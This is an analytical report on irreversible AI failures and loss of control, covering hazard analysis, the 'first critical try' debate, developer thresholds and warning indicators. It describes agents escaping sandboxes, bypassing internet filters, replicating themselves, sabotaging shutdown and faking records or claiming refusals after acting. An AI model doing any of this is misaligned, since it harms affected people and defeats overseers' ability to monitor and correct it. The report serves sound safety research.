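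An agent could instead recognise for itself when to stop or ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should not. The agent has to get both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

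*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents that saw only part of the relevant information before an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned another record that also matched the request, but the cancellation had already gone through. Three newer Claude and GPT models did much better in a related test. They always acted when nothing else depended on the item, and never acted when something did. That test was easier than recognizing a danger that no tool reports, because the agents were told whether anything depended on the item.

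### Hazard analysis with STPA

People can also look for irreversible failures in the whole organisation around an AI system. Barrett and colleagues apply *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a four-step safety engineering method, to loss of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they examine how each control action could be unsafe, and finally they work out why that might happen.

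A control action can be unsafe in four ways. OpenAI's power to stop ExploitGym illustrates them:

- **Nobody takes the action when it is needed.** Staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.
- **Somebody takes it when it is not needed.** Stopping an agent halfway through a repair, for example, could leave a database unusable.
- **Somebody takes it at the wrong time.** On 19 July, responders began stopping the test more than five hours after the alert.
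- **It lasts for the wrong length of time.** Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

Analysts are meant to use this method beforehand to ask what could cause each failure, although it is easy to fill in afterwards. For instance, before a hacking test, they could decide which kinds of suspicious behaviour should end the test.

STPA doesn't require a complete list of states, and it can find accidents in which every component works as designed. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods could miss, but they warn that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every hazard. Their analysis covers a simple control structure during normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and systems that change their own training, and they consider it an open question whether the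 approach would work for AI systems far more capable than today's.

STPA also doesn't sort losses by whether people can repair them. Analysts have to consider separately whether each loss is repairable, and it would be sensible to do this first.

### Incomplete knowledge and other people

A viability kernel is exact only if the description of the world is correct. The company may think it is in state A when its backups have been failing for a month and it is in state B, where deleting the live data leads straight to a trap. If there is a 20% chance that the backup is useless, the deletion has only an 80% chance of being reversible. The company could test the backup by restoring it to a spare machine before deleting anything.

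Knowing that an action can be undone doesn't help if nobody knows how to undo it. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a traveller has two maps that are equally likely to be correct. Each shows a route home, but the routes start in different directions. If a wrong turn is final, the traveller has only a 50% chance of returning. People may also lack any reliable model of an action's consequences, as they do for mirror bacteria.

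Other people can also make an action impossible to undo. If somebody else might delete the live data at any moment, state B is no longer safe, because they could do so before the company makes a backup. The kernel must then include only states from which the company can stay safe whatever the other person does.

Undoing a mistake can destroy someone else's work. *Can You Undo It?* describes restoring a file to its state before an agent's edit, after someone else had changed another paragraph. The restored file matched the original exactly, but the other person's change was lost. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

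### Combined actions

Actions that can each be undone may be irreversible in combination. A company with live data and a backup can recover from deleting the backup by making a new one, or from deleting the live data by restoring the backup. If it deletes both, it can't recover the data. A check that examines each command only from the starting state would approve both deletions. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly argue that safety is a property of whole policies, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can include the same action in the same state.

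An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends a message can disclose the file, even though reading it changes nothing and sending a message may be harmless on its own. *Can You Undo It?* tests a rule that treats outgoing communication as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless people have approved the destination. In recordings of agents under attack, the rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases that the researchers could trace. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule would have added nine requests for approval to the simpler rule's 1,895.

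All 11 additional cases depended on treating visiting a web page as a possible way to send information out, which is reasonable because an agent can put confidential text in the address it requests. But these were recordings from a single model, so they don't show what an agent would have done after being paused. The rule also tracks one session at a time. If one agent reads the file and passes its contents to another, checking either session alone could miss the connection.

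The order of actions also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can limit every later correction in a long task. An agent that backs up a database before changing it keeps more options than one that backs it up afterward.

### Which differences count

Under a strict enough definition, every action is irreversible, since even running a program uses time and electricity that nobody can get back. *Revisable by Design* leaves time and electricity out of its description of the agent's state because they don't affect what to roll back. Software can also leave small traces. *Can You Undo It?* reports that creating and then deleting a certain kind of database table left behind an empty internal table, which would rarely matter to anybody.

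In another test, the documented way to undo a step in Git (a program that tracks changes to files) restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Someone who checked only the files would think the undo had worked.

People have to decide which differences matter before they can predict whether an action is reversible. If they include too many, the agent needs permission for everything, and reviewers may start approving requests without reading them. If they include too few, the agent may destroy something valuable that nobody thought to list. The looser definition based on rewards can also miss important harm, because a database can earn as much money as before even after its customers' private data becomes public.

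A developer can make the question easier to answer by naming what must remain recoverable, such as customer records, clean copies of logs and the ability to shut the system down. It should do this before the agent starts work, because after a loss people have an incentive to decide that whatever they restored is as good as what they lost.

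## Whether recoverable failures teach enough to prevent permanent ones

People usually make a technology safer by studying the failures they survive and changing the next version. Nearly every AI failure so far has allowed this, because people could investigate it and try again. But a permanent failure might happen under conditions that no recoverable failure had involved, and the earlier lessons might not be enough to prevent it.

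### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the decisive moment the "first critical try". It is the first time people run an AI system that is capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. His argument has five steps:

1. Above some level of capability, a system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try.
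2. Developers therefore have to build and test their safety methods where failure is survivable.
3. A more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, so the dangerous setting differs from the tests.
4. Some problems appear only in the dangerous setting, and others return there after an early fix seemed to remove them.
5. The safety methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them.

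Yudkowsky's main example of a problem that appears late is deception. A system whose aims conflict with its developers' has good reason to behave well while they can easily retrain or delete it, but it might behave differently once it could get away with misbehaving. In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

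Developers can try to provoke such problems early, as researchers did in the laboratory studies where models tried to copy their weights. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if people can foresee the problems that will appear later, produce them in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work on a stronger one. He doubts that anyone will manage all three, but expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

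Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that experiments teach nothing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the comments on the 2026 essay, complained that Yudkowsky often blurs that claim with the claim about the first critical try. The essay makes clear that Yudkowsky thinks people will learn something, but not enough. One commenter replied that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that the essay does little to settle it.

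The essay does have good examples of careful people learning a lot and still failing. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 after years of preparation, with experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics. NASA lost contact with it 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced such a long period of weightlessness.

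### Why the first try might fail

Having only one try doesn't by itself make disaster likely. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since you can't learn from a fatal poisoning, but it isn't worrying because the water is almost certainly fine. He also notes that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions.

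So the argument also needs a reason to expect failure, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), summarises its core argument in three premises:

- Current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high scores.
- The world such a system would most want is one that people would find basically worthless.
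- A superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

It would follow that building superintelligence with current methods ends in catastrophe.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise, because models learn from human writing and acquire concepts such as honesty early on. His main reply is that a system could be safe without exactly the right goals. It would need to follow instructions and reliably refuse certain actions, such as escaping or seizing power. He compares this to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He also argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour in current models as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easier.

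But he concedes that a system might find a harmful route that its refusals don't cover, or might only pretend to have the right refusals. He also thinks relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.

### Generalising without room for mistakes

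In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls a situation a *dangerous input* if it gives an AI system a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Developers want the system to reject that chance, but they can't check directly whether it will without risking the catastrophe. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

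This alone might not be so hard, since most people can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had the chance. Carlsmith lists five things that make it harder with AI:

- People may be unable to tell whether the system behaved well, even in a safe test.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still not know how to train it away.
- Some situations are safe but unavailable. Nobody can test how a system would behave after a technology that doesn't exist yet has appeared.
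- The system may be working against the tests.
- People can't follow most of what happens inside it.

There are also fewer safe ways to test AI systems as they improve. Even a conversation, which is harmless with a weak model, might be harmful with a system that is extremely good at manipulation.

Succeeding once wouldn't end the problem, because each more capable generation brings new dangerous inputs. If developers had an independent 95% chance of success with each generation, they would get through ten generations only about 60% of the time.

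Carlsmith expects later steps to be more likely to succeed, because each success is evidence that the method works and produces a system that could help with the next step. A system that only appeared safe would provide misleading evidence and bad help, so his plan depends heavily on preventing deception. If developers could rule out deception, they could study how a system's behaviour changes between familiar and unfamiliar safe situations.

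### Low-stakes alignment

Learning from mistakes works well in what Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a *low-stakes* situation, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. If the system starts behaving badly, its developer collects the new data, retrains it and accepts the small loss in the meantime. Nobody has to anticipate difficult situations, because the system can learn from them when they occur.

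The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the system behaves perfectly afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Leaving out a constant, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that was aligned from the start, within:

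ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $100 and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit on total losses is $100 × 10 × 1,000 (the square root of a million), or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking because the system makes most of its mistakes early.

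An irreversible action breaks the assumption that ρ is small. Deleting a file that has a backup does little harm, because good behaviour afterwards includes restoring it, but if the system deletes the only copy, the file's value is lost however well the system behaves from then on. If one decision could destroy a company worth $1 billion, then ρ is $1 billion and the limit for the same million decisions is $10 trillion. The company can't lose that much, so the limit no longer protects it. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is the extreme case, in which the first decision permanently determines the outcome.

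Damage to the retraining process violates a different assumption, that k is limited. Each later mistake might be small, but people can no longer correct any of them. According to Yudkowsky, something similar happened to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio, and in 1982 they sent one to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another.

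In July's attack on Hugging Face, the agents took thousands of actions before OpenAI connected them with the attack, so k was large. The loss still stayed fairly small because most of those actions did little permanent damage.

Even without irreversible actions, Christiano's result has limits. Researchers can prove this kind of bound for simple mathematical problems but not for neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The result also requires a good measure of which decisions were better. If people can't understand what a system is doing, passive loss of control could happen as things get steadily worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks worth correcting.

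### Replies to the argument

Many researchers expect AI capability to grow gradually enough for developers to practise on systems just below the dangerous level. Sam Marks, also quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, adds that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve. The agents in July fit this description, since the falsified records investigators found were small and obvious.

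Yudkowsky answers with the fall of France in 1940. France had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but German forces came through the Ardennes forest, where France had expected any advance to be slow. The battalions arrived one after another, which was gradual in a sense, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between them. Gradual change is useful only if people can learn and respond before the next step. A commenter fairly objected that Germany also had only one chance and its plan worked, so having a single try doesn't determine how likely failure is.

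Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in an interview described in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that people will pass a much less visible transition before they lose control. It comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to prevent it. He says most of the people he talks to think this has already happened, but that is an informal impression, and nobody knows either length of time.

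Studying clumsy early attempts at deception also teaches developers less about the attempts they fail to catch. If developers train away every deception they detect, the remaining deceptions will tend to be the ones their methods miss. A drop in detected cases could then mean that the models had become either more honest or better at hiding their deception.

Another reply is that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers make it a top priority to build safeguards that let them catch and fix a misaligned model, even if they can't reliably produce an aligned one. This is a sensible way to lower the chance of disaster. But Yudkowsky points out that the safeguards as a whole must still work the first time they face a system that could permanently defeat them. They also need to be independent, because several monitors with the same blind spot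 are little better than one.

The first serious escape might also be survivable. Carlsmith calls the ability to disempower all of humanity a *decisive strategic advantage*, and distinguishes four ways AI systems could have it.

| Who could succeed | What would have to happen | How people might avoid this situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
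| Several systems together | They all try, and coordinate | Rely less on AI systems to guard one another, or prevent them from coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately over a short period | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long period | They all seek power, perhaps months apart | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

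If no AI system could take over alone, people could recover from one escape and use what they learned against the next. Two escapes six months apart would be much easier to handle than two in the same week. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single system from being able to take over alone. He doubts that this will be easy, because stopping a superintelligent system may require other superintelligent systems, which could then cooperate with it.

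This reply works better for takeovers than for releases. A world with many competing AI systems might be able to stop any one of them, but it couldn't recall a released pathogen or published model weights.

### What developers changed in 2026

There were warnings before July's attack. Booth reports that in April Anthropic disclosed that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access. The company found out after the model emailed a researcher. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside OpenAI. The day before OpenAI announced the July attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its sandbox.

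After July, developers patched the flaws and also paused some training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and adopted its half-hour limits for dealing with alerts. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

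On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run still got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to the agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). In late October, agents running on Google's Gemini attacked Epoch AI's website and repeatedly got around attempts to block them.

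OpenAI seems to have learned to stop sooner. In June, staff saw an alert and let the test continue. In September, the company interrupted valuable work over an incident with no reported serious damage. The evidence on containment is much less encouraging. The employee who spoke to Booth said OpenAI always tries to patch the ways out, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Yudkowsky's argument implies that problems will return after a first fix. But flaws also keep appearing in ordinary software, so the recurrences are only weak evidence for his view of much more capable systems.

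### Warnings or security failures

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. In Booth's article, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, says that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's wasn't properly sealed because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. On this view, the incidents mostly show that AI companies neglected precautions that other industries have used for years.

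Khlaaf is right about the sandbox, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests support her. But weak security better explains how the agents got out than what they did next. Techdirt itself quotes the UK AI Security Institute on the agent that used invented identities to get malicious code accepted. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful programs, behavior the institute had never seen before. A stronger sandbox would have protected those people, but developers would still have had a model willing to deceive people.

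The incidents are much better evidence of cheating than of any desire for power. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, which fits Carlsmith's observation in 2025 that models mostly misbehaved in pursuit of goals people could recognise. A developer can learn a lot from these cases about agents that break rules to finish a task, but much less about a system that behaves well until it can safely misbehave, because such a system would have had little reason to join in. But an agent that doesn't want power can still do permanent damage. The agents might have wiped Hugging Face's storage if that had helped with the test.

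Even experienced researchers misjudged what had happened in July. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped and left one another notes, according to Techdirt. Instead, more than a thousand agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had also assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but they had worked out a general method for recovering the answer to any task in the test. Her surprise suggests that Yudkowsky's first condition, foreseeing the problems, is hard to meet. But she and her colleagues learned this without a catastrophe, which is the kind of learning his critics are counting on.

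People also have to act on what they learn. According to Gardels, the head of one AI company told Russell that governments wouldn't step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Governments have since responded to much smaller incidents. In October, for example, the White House told companies to report runaway agents immediately. That will help officials find out about failures sooner, but it doesn't require a developer to fix the cause before training a more capable model.

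## Warning signs, thresholds and the decision to act early

People have to act to prevent a permanent failure before they can be sure it will happen. They need signs that a point of no return is close, and they have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Developers mostly test what their models can do, while security analysts look for suspicious behaviour in systems already in use. Other researchers ask whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided to.

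### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. This requirement applies once the model could do enough damage, even if it has done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and research that improves AI itself. A model reaches the *High* level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the *Critical* level if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, so its rule was to halt development of any model that reached it until it had done so.

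One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement would probably give a late warning. A model meets it by helping OpenAI advance a full generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would bring about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, or roughly three generations. The other test, whether a research agent is better than any human scientist, is meant to give earlier warning.

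Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound, because the same model may later do more with better tools or prompts. A company that waited for proof that a model was dangerous could therefore work with it for some time before acting.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it was still developing, without proof that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule them out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary, but OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection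 for the model's weights.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, and still went on to release the model. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions for working with Astra, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

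OpenAI has since added more checks before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. By November, the company required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Earlier checks matter for irreversible failures because a model could copy its weights or damage oversight systems long before anyone released it.

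### Which harms count

OpenAI sets a threshold only for a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm without frontier AI. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

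Because of the "or" in this test, an immediate disaster counts even if people could eventually repair the damage, while a slow one counts only if there is no feasible remedy. The test therefore excludes harm that builds up gradually and that people could still repair at each stage, even if they probably won't. Passive loss of control could look like this for years.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects to requiring all five criteria and worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with some risks until it is too late. The fifth criterion came from Meta, and thezvi suspects it is the only technical reason OpenAI no longer sets a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI says only that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society.

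A short list is defensible because a policy that can halt development would be hard to follow if it covered every conceivable harm. OpenAI also keeps a second list of *research categories*, which it studies without setting thresholds. But because a risk must be measurable to get a threshold, a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets none, even though it may be the one people are least likely to notice in time.

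The criterion may not last. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. No replacement seems to have appeared yet. OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Its definition of a serious risk omits the "instantaneous or irremediable" test and sets a much lower bar for severity, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

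### Replication as a threshold

Air and colleagues, who ran Palisade's copying experiment, say that autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI. Replication might seem an obvious threshold, since people may be unable to find every copy.

According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Air and colleagues don't give Anthropic's reasons.

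According to OpenAI's own documents, the first version of its Preparedness Framework had a threshold for "model autonomy", which included replication. In 2025 OpenAI split this category. It kept a threshold for self-improvement, which it considered a distinct, new and potentially irremediable risk, and made replication a research category. OpenAI said its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough for a threshold, but that the risk deserved more research and might qualify later.

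However, OpenAI's replication category covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using abilities that already have thresholds. Palisade's agents broke into other machines to install copies of themselves, so a model that did this against well-defended targets could cross the cyber threshold instead. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, and its example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". OpenAI says it won't release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it calls most of these tiers exploratory.

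Palisade is right about the Preparedness Framework, but replication may still affect what OpenAI releases. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI doesn't specify what result would make replication a threshold again. The success rates Palisade measured rose so fast between generations of models that OpenAI may have little time to decide this after the ability appears.

### Seven warning indicators

Capability tests are less useful for detecting what a model is inclined to do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to get early warning of attacks. Analysts first choose *indicators*, the developments to watch for. An *indication* is evidence that one of these developments is happening. The report proposes seven indicators.

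| Indicator | Behaviour | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or recruiting people or other AI systems to get around controls | Behaviour that depends on how easily a user is influenced |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Different answers in tests and in real use |
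| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors or a disabled shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, tools or help beyond what people have allowed | Unexpected network connections or requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | A chatbot that flatters users because this earned high ratings in training |
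| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe after release | Reasoning that slowly gets worse, or unrecorded changes to the model |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indications of all seven. In one of Palisade's earlier experiments, for example, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model.

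They also propose a warning scale. At Level 0 there are no warning signs, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern of them. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, several indicators occur together, or systems conceal what they are doing and cause measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and attempts to fix them don't work. The scale also marks the point after which people can no longer restore a safe state without destructive measures.

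The levels are hard to apply to real cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database showed deception, scheming and self-preservation. They report that it created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, though that motive is inferred. As they describe it, the incident meets several of the conditions for Level 4, even though Lemkin got his data back. By contrast, the July attack on Hugging Face began in what was supposed to be a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents broke into a real company.

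The scale therefore tracks how often suspicious behaviours appear and in what combination, which is only loosely related to whether people can still recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise other limits: loss of control may come through a route nobody anticipated, systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and at the higher levels systems may act too fast for people to contain them. The researchers take no position on the current level.

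### Signs that developers and outsiders can see

A developer can observe its own agents better than anyone else can. OpenAI now looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, has other models review its reasoning and actions, and uses AI agents to examine whole transcripts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

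The incident of 20 September is better evidence, because the monitors had to detect it as it happened. They flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. These responses are fast enough to interrupt many attacks. But this kind of warning comes only after a harmful action has begun, which gives staff time to stop a test but is too late for governments to write a law.

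Outsiders have far less information. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and human rights investigations to find out whether public sources could reveal a loss of control. They identified 12 kinds of trace and rated how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

Bollinger and colleagues rated only two traces high for both feasibility and how much they would reveal. One is users' published conversations with AI systems, which may show a system deceiving or manipulating someone. The other is work that goes far beyond the task or is far too sophisticated for it. An AI system copying itself across machines would also be very revealing, but it was the only trace they rated low for feasibility. They would raise that rating to high if regulators had access to private data.

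Their most promising technical method is to monitor traffic to the few companies that run frontier models, since agents that depend on those models have to contact the companies. This wouldn't detect a model running from copied weights on its own hardware, which is also harder to stop.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that people can't use public sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They had no confirmed case to test their methods on. Since then, volunteers and Transluce have found traces of stray agents, which suggests the general approach can work. But Transluce's report came months after the activity began, so outsiders may be more useful for finding what developers missed than for stopping an attack.

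For now, Bollinger and colleagues would give more attention to legitimately deployed agents that go beyond their role. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was fixing a routine bug when it decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. As agents prove useful, people also check their work less and hand over decisions without meaning to. The warning sign is then people's behaviour, and it may appear in budgets or purchasing records sooner than in the agent's logs.

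### How good the evidence is

Even a clear experimental result may be a poor guide to what a model would do in real use. In their review of 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues therefore graded the tests as well as the findings. They asked whether each test measured the right property, covered all of it, and gave a result that would hold outside the experiment. Three of them scored each study separately, and the majority decided the score.

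A study with an insufficient score on any of these questions counted as "speculative". A study that mostly warranted caution made the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on its findings, and one with mostly reasonable scores could make it "highly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then weighed the studies of each property against one another.

| Property | Overall rating | Evidence |
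|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, including several independent demonstrations |
| Reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agreed, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |
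| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies pointed in opposite directions |

None of the properties was rated highly plausible, mainly because the experiments were artificial. The rating for situational awareness depended especially on how strictly it was scored, because models may just repeat memorised facts about themselves. Stricter scoring gave a rating of "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could have given "weakly plausible".

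Models may be able to replicate despite the "speculative" rating. The review stops at mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Palisade measured. Palisade's experiment would strengthen the evidence of ability, but its targets were easy, which probably makes it a less reliable guide to real networks. The July attack is also relevant to the rating for reward hacking, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

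The choice of studies may bias the result in the other direction. Uuk and colleagues chose some because they were influential, and dramatic positive findings tend to attract more attention than experiments that find no effect. The evidence still came out as only weakly plausible.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever produce strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model would escape would have to give it a real chance to escape. If regulators demanded evidence that strong before acting, perhaps only an accident could provide it. Uuk and colleagues recommend investing in more realistic tests and better monitoring, without dismissing the risk or diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

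### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

People could also have clear evidence of danger but no longer be able to act on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what would prevent major governments from restraining AI development if they later wanted to. He assumes they would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and inspect one another. He lists 15 ways this plan could become much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be.

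| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; developers learn to train across scattered computers; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
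| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a much more efficient approach appears; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an autonomous model gets loose |

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the pathways can lead into one another, so a reversible failure can have irreversible results if it lasts long enough. For example, Barnett rates weak enforcement as reversible. But if governments agree to restrict research and nobody enforces the agreement, researchers may find more efficient ways to train models, someone may use them to train a dangerous model, and the model may leak. Governments could then start enforcing the agreement, but they couldn't make researchers forget the methods or prove that every copy of the model was gone.

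Society's dependence on AI also grows slowly. Each year, businesses, armed forces and individuals may rely on it more, and investors may put more money into projects that assume further progress. Restrictions would still be technically possible, but they would become more expensive and less popular. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing safe models, partly to reduce this cost.

Barnett thinks there are no clear points of no return for governments to watch for. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether it could help build a catastrophically dangerous successor. People might discover a threshold only after passing it.

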